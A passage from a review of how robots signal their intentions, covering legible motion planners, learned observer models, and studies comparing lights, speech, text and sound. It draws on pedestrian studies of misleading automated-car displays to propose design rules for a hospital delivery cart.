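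*SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) summarises a solution by Nikolaidis and colleagues. Their planner projects the path and the goals onto a plane facing the observer, as in a photograph taken from where she is standing, and then applies the formula there. It can also account for objects that block her view.

*Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) adapts the idea to service robots that move around a room. Its planner predicts how the robot would normally drive to each possible goal. It then rewards movement in the direction the robot would take to the true goal and penalises movement in the directions it would take to the others. Movement counts only while the robot is within the observer's field of view, set at 120 degrees. A camera estimates which way her head is turned, and the robot replans when she looks elsewhere. An added penalty encourages the robot to stay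 where she can see it.

Amirian and colleagues tried this in a simulated restaurant, where a robot brings orders to tables in view of many people. They cite earlier work in which paths planned for one person's view helped that person infer the goal but could make it harder for others to do so. In the hospital corridor, the cart would have to plan its path for either the visitor walking towards it or the nurse behind it.

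### What the observer doesn't know

A person who can see the robot clearly may still lack information that the robot has. *Conveying Intention by Motions With Awareness of Information Asymmetry* (Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a room containing an apple and a pear. A robot heading for the apple curves away from the pear to make its goal clear. This works if the observer can see both fruits. But if the pear is hidden from her, the robot seems to be avoiding the only fruit she can see, and she concludes that the apple isn't its goal.

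One planner keeps separate estimates of what the robot has seen, what the observer has seen, and what the observer thinks the robot has seen. In a simulation and a study with people, its movements conveyed the robot's intention better than those of a planner that assumed the robot and observer knew the same things.

Persiani and Hellström likewise say that the robot has to judge its plan by the observer's picture of the task, which may be wrong. In their formulation, the robot aims for the observer to think that its goal is G. They assume that every plan the robot makes has exactly one counterpart in the observer's picture, and leave aside cases where the two differ so much that the robot would have to explain itself.

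The problem of the hidden pear can also arise in the corridor. If the visitor hasn't noticed the door to Ward 4, a cart that edges left to show that it isn't going to the lifts seems to be drifting towards her for no reason. A better planner helps only if the cart can estimate what she has noticed. Head direction is a rough guide, since people can look straight at a door without noticing it.

### Third goals and clutter

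Adding a third goal M at (0, 4), between L and R, makes the robot's goal harder to infer. When a robot going straight to M is halfway there, at (0, 2), an observer with k = 5 gives M a probability of only 0.47, with the rest split between L and R. Bending the path lowers the probability of M further. At (0.5, 2), it is 0.33, while R's is 0.61. In Dragan and Srinivasa's own three-goal scene, the most legible path to the middle goal was also the straight one. If the straight path isn't clear enough, the robot needs an explicit signal.

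Adding the neighbouring goal M also lowers R's probability at the halfway point of the straight path, from 0.90 to 0.61. At (1, 2) on the wider path the probability is 0.85, so the detour raises it by more than it did with two goals.

*Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of clutter in person. Forty people watched two Baxter robots, each with two arms and a screen for a face, reach for objects on two tables. One table had five objects in a row and the other had 20. The researchers paused each movement partway and asked participants to rank up to five guesses about the target.

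The researchers compared their own planner with an existing one by Bodden and colleagues, which keeps the hand high until it is over the target and then lowers it. The new planner treats the target as attracting the hand and every other object as repelling it, so the hand steers around the wrong objects. The two did about equally well with five objects, but the new planner was significantly more legible with 20. A good result on a tidy table is therefore weak evidence of how a planner will do on a crowded one, and most of the studies Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues review used tidy tables.

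Their measure of clutter is flawed because it compares the objects' positions with an even spread, and so treats perfectly even spacing as no clutter. A tightly packed shelf of identical boxes would count as uncluttered, although people might find it very hard to tell which box a robot was reaching for.

### Learning the observer model from data

In the observer models described so far, a researcher decides what people expect and writes it as a cost function. An engineer can see why such a model rates one path above another, and the model works in a new room without retraining. But it can be badly wrong about what people expect from a robot like HERB.

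Wallkötter and colleagues propose learning the model instead. In SLOT-V, a neural network scores each point on a path by how well it fits a given goal. The system adds up the scores for each goal and converts the totals into probabilities. It then adjusts the network until these probabilities match a set of labels. The labels could come from an ordinary user study in which people watch a movement and guess the goal. If 70% guess "the red cube", the network learns to predict 0.7 for that goal.

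In their experiments, Wallkötter and colleagues generated random movements of a simulated arm and labelled them with four existing hand-built formulas, including Dragan and colleagues', instead of human guesses. The network learned to predict these labels closely and kept performing well when the number or position of the cubes changed. It also needed less data than a competing learning method. This shows that the network can represent the formulas, but not whether it would represent people any better than the formulas do.

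Human labels would help most where intuition fails, as it did with HERB. But a network trained on everyone's guesses learns to predict what an average observer expects, which may not match what any actual person expects if people disagree about how the robot will move.

### Planners that generate the whole movement

More recent planners use diffusion models, neural networks that start with random noise and remove it step by step until a plausible movement remains. Engineers train the model on example movements, then steer it towards legible ones. Legibility Diffuser, a 2024 system by Bronars and colleagues, does this by pushing the movement away from the wrong goal.

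*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner with an adjustable setting for how clearly movement reveals the goal. A setting of 1 is meant to produce the clearest movement, 0 predictable movement and −1 movement that hides the goal. In a simulated 3D reaching task at the clearest setting, the planner scored 3.88 on a measure of distance from the wrong object, compared with 3.85 for Legibility Diffuser and 3.05 for an ordinary diffusion planner.

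To label the training examples, Shi and colleagues use a much simpler observer model than the 2013 one. It uses only the robot's current position and assumes that a goal is more likely the closer the robot is to it. When L and R are the only goals, the probabilities it assigns depend only on how far left or right the robot has moved. It assigns R the same probability when the robot is at (1, 2) as when the robot has reached R, and a higher probability at (3, 2), so only the range of the training examples keeps the planner from choosing extreme paths.

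*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that exaggerates the robot's movement only when another possible goal lies near its route. The planner draws an ellipse around the route from the robot to its goal. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, a small added network steers the movement towards the legible style. Otherwise, a second network steers it towards efficiency. The researchers trained the first network on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the second on the most efficient fifth, and left the main diffusion model unchanged.

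The table shows their results for a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks. Higher is better in every column, and "separation" means keeping away from the wrong block.

| Planner | Separation, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Separation, clear scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion planner | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
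| Jacquet Crétides and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In ambiguous scenes, the new planner gives up some separation for a much shorter path, and in clear ones it wastes little movement. It is unlikely to exaggerate more than its demonstrations did, which gives it a sort of built-in trust region. It ran on a real arm but took about five seconds to produce a movement, by which time a visitor two seconds away from the cart would have passed it. Liu and colleagues' shared-control arm avoids this delay by choosing one small movement at a time, 30 times a second.

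Neither diffusion study included human observers, and both groups name this as future work. Until then, the separation scores deserve caution, because a path that swings extremely wide scores better than a modest one, and Dragan and Srinivasa's follow-up showed that such paths confuse people. The newer planners are better at producing a chosen style of movement, but they are no better grounded in evidence of what people infer from it.

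### Does legible movement bring better corrections?

A person supervising a robot arm can push it towards the right place if it seems to be making a mistake. Some robots learn from these pushes, and the timing of a push may show what the person thought the robot was doing. Two 2026 papers on learning from corrections, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* and *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, therefore use Dragan and colleagues' legibility formula to describe the robot's movement. Legible movement would be more useful if it also led people to correct a robot sooner and more accurately.

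Wang and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study of people supervising a robot arm. Each person watched 64 attempts. The arm moved in a legible, predictable or deliberately misleading way, and was programmed to succeed in either 25% or 75% of its attempts. Ten people saw each of the six combinations. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections, but it was following a fixed script.

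Legible movement didn't make people significantly better at judging whether the robot needed correcting, and the study found no evidence that they stepped in earlier. With only ten people in each group, it could have missed a modest benefit. For the robot that usually failed, how hard people pushed was less closely related to how precise their corrections were when it moved legibly than when it moved predictably.

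The finding about competence described earlier is based on four error rates reported by Wang and colleagues. People missed 11.3% of the needed corrections with the poor robot and 2.8% with the good one. They made unnecessary corrections in 2.0% of the poor robot's successful attempts and 9.8% of the good one's.

These figures conflict with others in the same paper. The poor robot planned to fail 48 times, so missing 11.3% of those failures means about five misses per person. It planned to succeed only 16 times, so those five should make up about a quarter of the attempts that people left alone, but the paper reports 4%. For the good robot, the same calculation gives 1%, but the paper reports 7%. Both published figures are roughly right if the labels for the two robots are swapped. People would then have trusted the good robot too much and corrected the poor one too readily, as Wang and colleagues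 had predicted. The finding about competence is therefore unreliable until they explain the discrepancy.

A swap would not affect the overall comparison between legible and predictable movement. That comparison showed no benefit from legible movement, perhaps because people acted late. With both kinds of movement, they waited on average until the arm had covered between 84% and 96% of its planned path. In the example with L and R, an observer with k = 5 who has watched 84% of the straight path is already 99.8% sure of the goal, so an exaggerated path could hardly make her more certain.

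## Choosing between lights, projection, sound, gesture and speech

When the cart's path can't reveal the turn early enough, the cart needs an explicit signal. The signal still has only about two seconds to reach the visitor, get her attention and make sense to her. No single channel does all three for everyone.

### What each channel can carry

Lights are cheap, work in noisy places and are visible from a distance. Their colour, rhythm and position can distinguish a few states, but only for people who have learned what each signal means. People behind the robot can't see a light strip on its front.

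People can read text without learning a code, but the size of the letters limits how far away they can read it. A person with normal (20/20) sight can just make out a letter about 1.5 millimetres tall for every metre of distance. For the visitor to read the cart's screen from 4.5 metres, the letters must be at least 7 millimetres tall, and much taller if she is to read them at a glance while walking.

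A robot can project its planned path onto the floor, which shows where it will go more precisely than a lamp can. But *Mirror Skin* (2025) points out that projection needs suitable lighting and that objects can block it.

Gestures show direction well. A pointing arm avoids the ambiguity of the word "left" when a robot and a listener face each other. Robots without arms can also gesture. The delivery robot in *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025) waves a motorised flagpole to attract attention and "nods" it towards a particular person.

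Sound reaches people who are facing the other way. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) notes that sound also works where there is too much to look at, but that loud surroundings can drown it out and that it can irritate people. The paper describes vibration as more local and less expressive. Because the person has to be touching or wearing something to feel it, vibration suits someone holding a joystick better than someone passing a robot in a corridor.

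People often can't tell what a sound without words is about. *What Does a Meow Mean?* (Chi, Rébola and Malle, 2026) presents signals designed for a robot cat that wears a small display on its collar. The cat used icons, sound or both, always with flashing coloured lights. In an online study, 315 people over 65 saw the cat in nine situations and were asked what it was trying to communicate. In the typical situation, 70% understood the icons without sound, 62% understood icons and sound together, and 41% understood the sound without icons.

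Meowing made a robot cat's medicine reminder harder to understand. When the cat silently showed a picture of pills, 85% of people understood the reminder, but only 62% did when it also meowed. Purring worked well without an icon in a story where someone was petting the cat. Sound seems better at conveying a mood or attracting attention than at delivering a specific message.

Speech can be as specific as text and doesn't require people to look, but it takes time. In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car announced aloud that it was slowing down. The announcement began 1.5 seconds after the car started braking and lasted 1.3 seconds. By then the visitor would already have met the cart. "Turning left" is shorter, but the cart has to say it before it starts to turn.

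Speech is also hard to ignore. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites a test in a Japanese shopping mall where about half of passers-by ignored a humanoid robot unless it asked them aloud not to.

### Lights or a talking humanoid

*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* reports an online survey, and a live repeat of it, in which researchers in Munich compared two sets of signals on the same wheeled robot. One set used the LED strip built into the robot's base. The other used a NAO, a small humanoid robot mounted on top of the base, which could speak, look and point.

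The researchers recruited 100 people for the online survey and excluded three who failed the attention checks. The remaining 97 watched videos of 5 to 20 seconds in random order and could replay them. For the live version, 139 visitors to the Deutsches Museum watched the real robot in groups of 5 to 30 and answered on their phones or on paper. Both groups picked the robot's message from a list of six answers, then rated how difficult the signal was to understand.

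| Message | LED strip | Humanoid | Chose the expected answer: LEDs | Chose the expected answer: humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for attention | White light pulsing twice a second | Waves and asks for assistance | 39% | 85% |
| Left turn | Yellow light sweeping along the strip | Looks and points left, says "Turning left" | 33% | 77% |
| Error | Red light pulsing once a second | Shakes its head, crosses its arms, says something went wrong | 77% | 91% |

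The robot also signalled that it was idle, with the strip pulsing green or the humanoid sitting still, and that its path was blocked.

The legibility score is the share of answers that matched the one the researchers marked correct. It averaged 0.65 online and 0.35 in the museum. Across both settings, it averaged 0.55 for the humanoid and 0.42 for the LEDs. These averages are low compared with the percentages in the table, presumably because people did worse on the idle and blocked-path messages.

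The percentages in the table combine the online and museum answers. The test for attention requests, for example, used 409 answers, more than either group alone could have given. Legibility was much lower in the museum, so the combined figures probably overstate how legible both sets of signals would be in live use.

The LEDs' results dropped the most from the online study to the museum. The researchers suggest noise, distractions and poor viewing angles as likely reasons. However, the museum visitors were different people from the online participants and couldn't replay anything, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of physical presence alone.

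The result for turning matters most to the visitor. People recognised the humanoid's signal more than twice as often as the yellow light. The researchers had modelled the light on car indicators, and they suspect that such lights lose some of their meaning away from the road. The visitor needs to know which way the cart will turn, but the study didn't test this, because the correct answer was only that the robot "announced to turn".

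The paper concludes that LEDs are "equally effective" for simple, safety-critical states such as errors, but in its own test the humanoid did significantly better for errors, with 91% against 77%. People also found the humanoid's error message easier to understand. A fairer conclusion is that a red light works well for errors and a humanoid with speech works better.

The results for the blocked-path message show that people associate red with faults, but they are poor evidence that lights are the better way to ask for help. When the LED strip pulsed red, 77% of people said the robot was communicating an error, compared with 54% for the humanoid with speech and 28% for the humanoid without it. People also rated the lights easiest to understand. But "the path is blocked" was not among the six possible answers, so someone who fully understood the humanoid's request to clear the obstacle could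 reasonably have chosen either "error" or "tried to get attention". The lights gave the same red pulse as for an error, so people couldn't have learned from it that the path was blocked.

This was the only message the researchers also tested without speech. For the others, they compared the whole set of humanoid signals with the lights, so it isn't clear how much the voice, the pointing and the humanoid's presence each contributed.

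An operator triggered every signal in the study by remote control to fit the scene. None of the signals was false, so the only errors the study could detect were people misreading them.

### Body language, lights, voice and text

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, tested the channels separately. The researchers filmed Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, in four situations: at a crosswalk, turning, passing a pedestrian and setting off. They made 78 videos of about ten seconds each and showed ten to each of 210 people online. After each video, participants chose the robot's next action from six options and rated their confidence and trust from 1 to 7.

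Without a signal, people were right about what the robot intended to do about 14% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Body language raised this to 44%. For example, the robot leaned or moved its arm in the direction of a turn, and crouched or bowed to give way. Accuracy was 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text.

With body language, people predicted the robot's action about three times as well as they did with no signal, but felt slightly less sure of their answers (4.2, against 4.7 with no signal). With text or speech, average confidence was above 5.5. Trust didn't differ significantly between the signals.

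The text and speech were easy to match to an answer, since the display read "TURNING LEFT" and one of the answers was "Turn Left". The researchers had also enlarged the display in the videos. They had not optimised the body movements, which ranked lowest, to be legible, so body language could do better than 44%. Cohen and colleagues accept that online videos may exaggerate the benefits of explicit signals, and the drop in the Munich museum suggests that this concern is justified.

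Still, both studies found that words announced movement better than lights did. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either study alone because they used such different robots and methods. Neither tested people who were walking towards the robot and had two seconds to react.

Combining matching signals didn't make people's predictions more accurate than the best explicit signal alone, although two explicit signals together gave the highest confidence, at 6.1. A second channel can still be useful, because its main purpose is to reach people who miss the first. These averages don't measure that benefit, since they come from people who could both see the display and hear the voice.

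### People who miss the signal

Bhat and Zhao (2022), in *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, interviewed 17 legally blind people, six of whom had come across delivery robots. One man was walking alone in San Francisco when he heard something between loud traffic noises, and then his cane touched a moving box. He had to feel it with his hand to work out what it was. Others worried that a robot would break their cane or confuse their guide dog. One had heard of guide dogs and delivery robots meeting when neither moved aside for the other.

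All 17 participants, 13 of them blind and four with low vision, wanted robots to make a distinctive sound. The four with low vision could also use some visual signals. Bhat and Zhao recommend bigger, brighter lights that use different blinking patterns instead of different colours, which also helps colour-blind people. Text would have to be very large, because someone with 20/200 vision, the threshold for legal blindness, needs letters ten times the normal height. The 7-millimetre minimum on the cart's screen would become 7 centimetres.

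Text is the obvious alternative to speech for deaf people, but *Using the Pepper Robot to Support Sign Language Communication* (2025) calls it only a partial solution and notes that robots that can sign are still rare.

Xu and colleagues studied what deaf and hard-of-hearing people need from an external interface, meaning the lights or displays on the outside of an automated vehicle. They began with two focus groups, in which six deaf or hard-of-hearing people and six specialists compared visual designs. Participants ranked a light bar first, followed by text and symbols, and ranked a light that followed the pedestrian to show that the car had detected them last. The visitor would also like to know that the cart has detected them, but this ranking suggests that a sensible message can still be hard to display well.

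In virtual reality, 32 people then crossed a road in front of an automated car. Half were deaf or hard of hearing.

| Visual signal | Trust (1–5) | Time from the start of braking to stepping into the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.30 | 7.10 s |
| Light strip | 3.78 | 6.36 s |
| Light strip and text | 4.30 | 6.03 s |
| Light strip and symbol | 4.25 | 6.09 s |

Adding text or a symbol to the lights significantly increased trust. It didn't clearly make people cross any sooner than the lights alone did.

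Spoken announcements raised trust from 3.74 to 4.08, with no sign that the benefit differed between the two groups. But 13 of the 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing participants wore hearing aids or implants during the test, so the result doesn't show that speech works for people who can't hear. Participants in this group disagreed widely about whether a car needs sound, but almost all agreed that it needs a visual signal.

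Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants looked at the car for 4.95 seconds on average, compared with 3.32 for the others. Age may explain the difference rather than hearing, since the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were about 20 years older on average.

The focus groups wanted the car to show what it was doing and let the pedestrian decide whether to cross. The text "SLOWING" and "STOPPED" did this. But the symbol for a stopped car was a walking figure, which means "go" at a traffic light. A pedestrian could easily read it as permission to cross both lanes, even though a driver in the next lane may not have stopped.

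There is less evidence on children. Lights can help those who can't read text yet, but Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) say in *eHMI for All* that making sure children interpret these displays properly remains a challenge, and their participants were all between 21 and 30.

### Several people and several vehicles

Colley and colleagues asked whether pedestrians, cyclists and drivers could all use the same signal. They put a cyan light band around all four sides of a simulated car, and the band pulsed slowly when the car was going to give way. Forty people, who were not told what the light meant, took all three roles in virtual reality, on foot, on a stationary bicycle and at a steering wheel.

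With the light band, average trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5, and people felt safer and found the task less demanding. These benefits didn't differ significantly between the three roles, and Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve them all.

People's behaviour was less uniform. With the light band, drivers entered the junction sooner (after 13.8 seconds instead of 15.1), cyclists entered later (20.2 seconds instead of 18.8), and pedestrians showed no significant change. A signal can therefore make cyclists feel safer and still slow them down, perhaps because they spend time looking at it. The study tested only cars that gave way to the participant, so its results don't cover what happens when the light is meant for someone else.

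A lamp sends the same message to everyone who can see it. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* used virtual reality to test cars that slowed either for the pedestrian or for a traffic light. In both cases, flashing headlights prompted the most crossings, while a pulsing light band made little difference compared with no signal. People know what flashing headlights usually mean, which seems to encourage them to cross even when the car isn't slowing for them.

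*Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles* (Wilbrink and Oehl, 2026) tested pedestrians who had to watch two automated cars approaching from opposite sides. The cars had a light band, a path drawn on the road, both signals or neither. The path, which would be visible only through augmented-reality glasses, became shorter when a car braked, and a white line showed where the car would stop. The researchers explained the signals to the 40 participants, who then saw them in a virtual-reality headset.

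When both cars gave way, people decided to cross after 13.9 seconds with no signal, 12.7 with the lights and 11.5 with the drawn path. From the speeds and distances in the paper, the cars must have stopped at about 12.8 seconds. People therefore decided to cross about a second after the cars stopped when there was no signal, and more than a second before the cars stopped when they could see the path. The cars had slowed to walking pace by then, but people were relying on the signal that they would stop completely, so crossing earlier is an improvement only if the signal is true.

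The drawn path reduced people's mental workload whether both cars, one car or neither gave way, but the light band reduced it only when both did. Using both signals together was no more demanding than using the path alone. Nearly everyone is currently without the glasses, and they would still be able to see the lights.

Displays may cause new difficulties while only some vehicles have them. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroergonomic evaluation of risk-warning eHMI penetration rates in vehicle platoons*, showed 24 people videos of lines of cars and asked them to choose gaps in which to cross. None, half or all of the cars had a display showing how risky it was to cross, based on how soon the car would arrive. People had a higher mental workload and a poorer grasp of the situation when half the cars had displays than when all of them did. They also crossed less often in front of cars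 with displays.

Equipping every car didn't significantly reduce workload or improve awareness compared with equipping none, although people's decisions followed the size of the gap more closely. The study was small and used videos, but it gives a hospital a reason to fit turn signals to all its carts at once.

### Matching the message to the channel

At Ward 4, the cart could play a short, distinctive tone and then say "turning left" while an arrow lights up on its display. The tone would make the visitor look up, and the arrow would help if she is deaf or doesn't speak the language. The arrow has to point to her right as she faces the cart, because that is the side she will see it move towards. These signals all describe the cart's own movement, so they are also true for the nurse behind it. Saying "Please go ahead" would be riskier, because the wrong person might act on it.

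Staff would have to listen to the cart all day, so the hospital might have it speak only when it turns across someone's path. No study has tested this combination on a moving cart. The table lists the best-supported choice for each message and how much evidence supports it.

| Message | First choice | Backup for people who miss it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is about to turn | Speech or text, with an arrow or pointing gesture | Use both speech and text | Moderate. The Munich study and Cohen and colleagues agree that words do better than lights, but neither tested approaching walkers. |
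| The robot needs someone's attention | Speech with a wave | Bright pulsing light | Moderate. There was a large difference in one study, which included live tests. |
| The robot has a fault | Red pulsing light, with speech if someone has to act | Text naming the fault | Moderate. Most people understood the light, but more understood the humanoid. |
| The path is blocked and someone has to clear it | Speech that names the obstacle | The same words as text | Weak. The only test didn't offer the right answer. |
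| A vehicle is giving way | Light band with text | Speech | Moderate for cars in virtual reality, from Xu and colleagues, Colley and colleagues and Wilbrink and Oehl. Weak for indoor robots. |
| The exact path and stopping point | Path drawn on the ground | Light band and speech | Weak for floor projection. One virtual-reality study supports augmented-reality glasses. |
| A robot is nearby | Distinctive sound | Large, bright light | Weak. The blind people whom Bhat and Zhao interviewed asked for it, but nobody tested a sound with them. |
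| The robot has detected this person | No clear choice | None established | Weak. Focus groups disliked the one design they saw. |

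## Keeping signals and movement in agreement

The cart's tone, arrow and spoken "turning left" help the visitor only if the cart then turns left. Most experiments on signals that contradict movement involve automated cars. On a road, a pedestrian who follows a car's display instead of watching the car could be killed.

### A car that signals and does not brake

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) put 60 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds, a room nine metres long where they could walk through a projected street. Each person tried 50 times to cross a single-lane road as an automated car came round a corner at 48 kilometres per hour. A white light band on the car pulsed when the car was going to give way. The consent form told participants that a lit band meant the car was yielding, and that a car with a dark band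 might or might not yield.

One group saw the band light up one second before the car started to brake, and the other group saw it light up one second after. In the first 36 trials, people saw the lit band 18 times, and the car gave way every time. On trials 37 and 50, the band lit up when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed and arrived just under three seconds later.

| People on the road as the car passed | Light before braking (28 people) | Light after braking (25 people) |
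|---|---|---|
| **First false signal** | 10 | 9 |
| **Second false signal** | 0 | 5 |

By comparison, before the first false signal, the car drove on with its band dark in more than 600 encounters, and only four people were on the road. This slightly overstates the difference, because the researchers had excluded seven people who often walked in front of cars that weren't stopping. Even so, the false signal clearly led people to walk into the road. Many started walking as soon as the light came on, and some noticed in time that the car wasn't stopping and stepped back.

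Kaleefathullah and colleagues call this "misuse" of the display, which seems harsh because the participants had been assured in writing that the light meant the car was yielding, and the light had been correct all 18 times.

When the signals were true, people entered the road earlier with the light than without it, and earliest in the group whose light came on before braking. The two groups did equally badly at the first false signal, and the group with the early light did better at the second, although the researchers had expected it to be more easily misled. They suggest that the early light gave people time to check that the car was slowing, so they could learn to make that check. They say this needs replicating.

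Except in one practice trial, people in the late-light group had seen the light come on only when the car was already braking. Nine of the 25 still walked out in front of a car that wasn't braking. Showing a signal only after the movement begins can prevent some false signals, but it doesn't teach people to check the movement for themselves.

Trust fell to around 2 out of 10 after each false signal and rose again on the next trial, but it didn't recover completely in the early-light group. Both groups entered the road later than before.

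### Braking and giving way

*Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (Eisele, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar recovery in a laboratory study in Dresden. People watched videos of an approaching car and indicated when they would cross. After the car failed to yield, their crossing decisions soon returned to what they had been before, but their trust took longer to recover.

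The study mainly compared two displays, one meaning "I am braking" and the other "I intend to yield to you". Both helped people recognise when a car was yielding, and an unlit display drew attention to a car that wasn't. But people repeatedly took the braking message to mean that the car would let them cross, even when it was slowing for some other reason. They still rated the two displays about equally.

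This is awkward for designers, because "I am braking" is the easier message to keep true, since wiring the lamp to the brakes would be enough. Whether a message about yielding is true depends on what the car does over the next several seconds and on which person it is yielding to. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, the virtual-reality study in which some cars slowed only for traffic ahead, found more collisions with flashing headlights than with an unfamiliar light band. Participants learned over the trials to rely less on the signal alone.

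The same problem arises if the cart slows for its turn. A screen that reads "SLOWING" would be accurate, but the visitor could reasonably think the cart was letting her pass, so she might walk into its path as it turned.

### Which cue people follow

In *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022) measured how far a false light signal can outweigh a vehicle's movement. In an online study, 149 people watched videos of a small automated car and a bus in a space shared by vehicles and pedestrians. Each video ended with the vehicle 11 metres away, and participants rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 7.

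| What the vehicle did | Small car | Bus |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its speed, no light | 1.89 | 1.66 |
| Kept its speed, with a false yielding light | 3.55 | 3.54 |
| Braked, no light | 3.96 | 3.78 |
| Braked, with a true yielding light | 5.75 | 5.67 |

The false light made people almost as willing to cross in front of a vehicle that kept its speed as in front of one that braked without a light. At 30 kilometres per hour, the vehicle that kept its speed would have reached them in 1.3 seconds.

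These were ratings of videos, and an earlier test by Dey and colleagues with a real car suggests the opposite. Lau, Jipp and Oehl report that when the signal and the movement disagreed in that test, people mainly followed the movement. Speed may be easier to judge in real life than on a screen. But people in that test only reported whether they would cross, whereas those in the Leeds simulator actually walked.

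The findings are compatible if people follow the movement when it is clear and the signal when it isn't. *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence* (Tian, Luo and Tan, 2025) offers some support for this. In the study, 23 people watched videos of a car that braked in three ways, with or without the words "please cross". The words made more difference when the car braked early but then stayed fairly fast, which left people unsure whether it was yielding.

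*From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a study with a real car and real crossings, found that people started crossing earlier when the car showed a yielding light. They felt safer and trusted the car more when the light came with early braking than with late braking.

A person can also contradict a vehicle's display. In *User Gesticulation Inside an Automated Vehicle with External Communication can Cause Confusion*, Colley, Wankmüller and colleagues showed 59 people online videos of a car that displayed "Stopping", "Cross" or nothing. Someone in one of the front seats waved, held up a hand to signal stop, or did neither. Although participants knew that the car was driving itself, they were confused and less confident about crossing when the display read "Cross" and the person in the driver's seat gestured for them to stop. "Stopping" caused less confusion. In a hospital,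 a porter walking beside the cart could cause the same confusion by waving a visitor through while the cart is turning.

### A signal that reverses

In the Leeds experiment, the light stayed on while the car drove past. A more careful design would change the signal as soon as the car's plan changes. In *The Matter of How and When*, Rettenmaier and Bengler (2021) tested a similar approach with 31 people in a driving simulator in Munich.

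Participants drove towards a stretch of road narrowed by a parked vehicle, while an automated car approached from the other side. The automated car showed a green arrow, moved towards the edge of the road and began to yield. Thirty metres before the narrow stretch, its software lost track of the participant's car. The arrow turned orange, and the automated car moved back towards the centre and drove on.

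Fifteen of the 31 drivers crashed, although all reported noticing the failure and in theory had enough time to avoid the crash. Comparable failures had led to crashes in 95% of cases in an earlier study that used a display, and in 97% in another that used sideways movement. Changing both cues together seems to help, though the studies tested different groups of people. Rettenmaier and Bengler conclude that an automated car should never change a manoeuvre it has announced.

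The crash rates are higher than they would be on a road because, once the simulated car had signalled, it didn't respond to anything the driver did. Reversals also have milder effects. In the earlier display study, *After you?!* (Rettenmaier, Albers and Bengler, 2020), drivers took longer to get through narrow stretches after a reversal and thought the display less useful.

### What carries over to a cart

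The collision figures for cars don't apply to a slow cart. A car at 48 kilometres per hour needs tens of metres to stop comfortably, but a cart rolling at 0.7 metres per second can stop in well under a metre. If the visitor steps in front of it, the cart can usually correct its mistake by stopping.

People's tendency to act on a signal probably carries over from cars to indoor carts, and could be stronger indoors because visitors have less movement to check the signal against. It soon becomes obvious whether a car is braking, but a cart that slows from 0.7 metres per second to 0.4 looks much the same as before.

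The evidence at lower speeds is limited to opinions. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) showed 36 people videos of a car approaching at 15 kilometres per hour in a car park. Trust in its light signal rose after a run of correct signals and fell after several false ones. People aged 65 and over consistently rated the signal higher than younger people did, even after the failures. The study doesn't show whether older people, who make up many of a hospital's visitors, would be more likely to walk into a cart's path.

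Participants in most of these experiments also knew what the signal meant, and some had seen it work many times. A first-time visitor to the hospital has no such experience, but a nurse who passes the cart ten times a day does, so staff are more likely to stop checking whether its signals are true. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians what they can and can't learn from displays. A hospital could teach its staff this, but it can hardly train every visitor.

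### Building agreement in

The alternative is to make it hard for the cart to send a false signal. Four design rules follow from the experiments. The time limits below are examples, and a hospital would need to test them on its own carts.

The software should calculate the arrow from the path set by the local planner, which does the steering. An arrow based on the global planner's route would light up near Ward 4 even if the local planner had just changed the path to go round an obstacle first. For example, the software could light the left arrow if the local path crosses the middle of the corridor within the next three seconds.

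The local planner keeps revising its path, so the arrow might flicker on and off. To prevent this, the controller has to commit to part of the path. Once the left arrow is lit, the cart must either turn left or stop. The arrow can't guarantee the turn, because the cart must always be able to stop.

**A robot should signal once its movement is under way or guaranteed.** If the cart waited until its wheels turned, the visitor would have too little time to react. Rettenmaier and Bengler found that drivers needed about 1.3 seconds to notice a signal, decide what to do and move a foot to the pedal. If the visitor needs about as long, she will walk 1.7 metres and the cart will roll 0.9 metres before she responds. Together they will close the gap by 2.6 metres, so the cart has to commit to the turn and signal it while they are still farther apart than that.

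A message such as "waiting for you" needs a stricter rule, because the visitor acts on it by walking in front of the cart. The cart should show the message only after it has stopped, and it should keep its brakes locked until she is out of its path.

Each message to a robot's signal lamp should carry the number of the planned path it describes and a time limit of, say, half a second. The lamp goes dark unless the controller renews the message for the same path within that time. If the planning software crashes, a turn arrow then goes out instead of staying lit for a turn that the robot is no longer planning. Speech can't expire this way because people will remember "turning left" after the loudspeaker has gone quiet. The robot should therefore announce aloud only movements it has already committed to.

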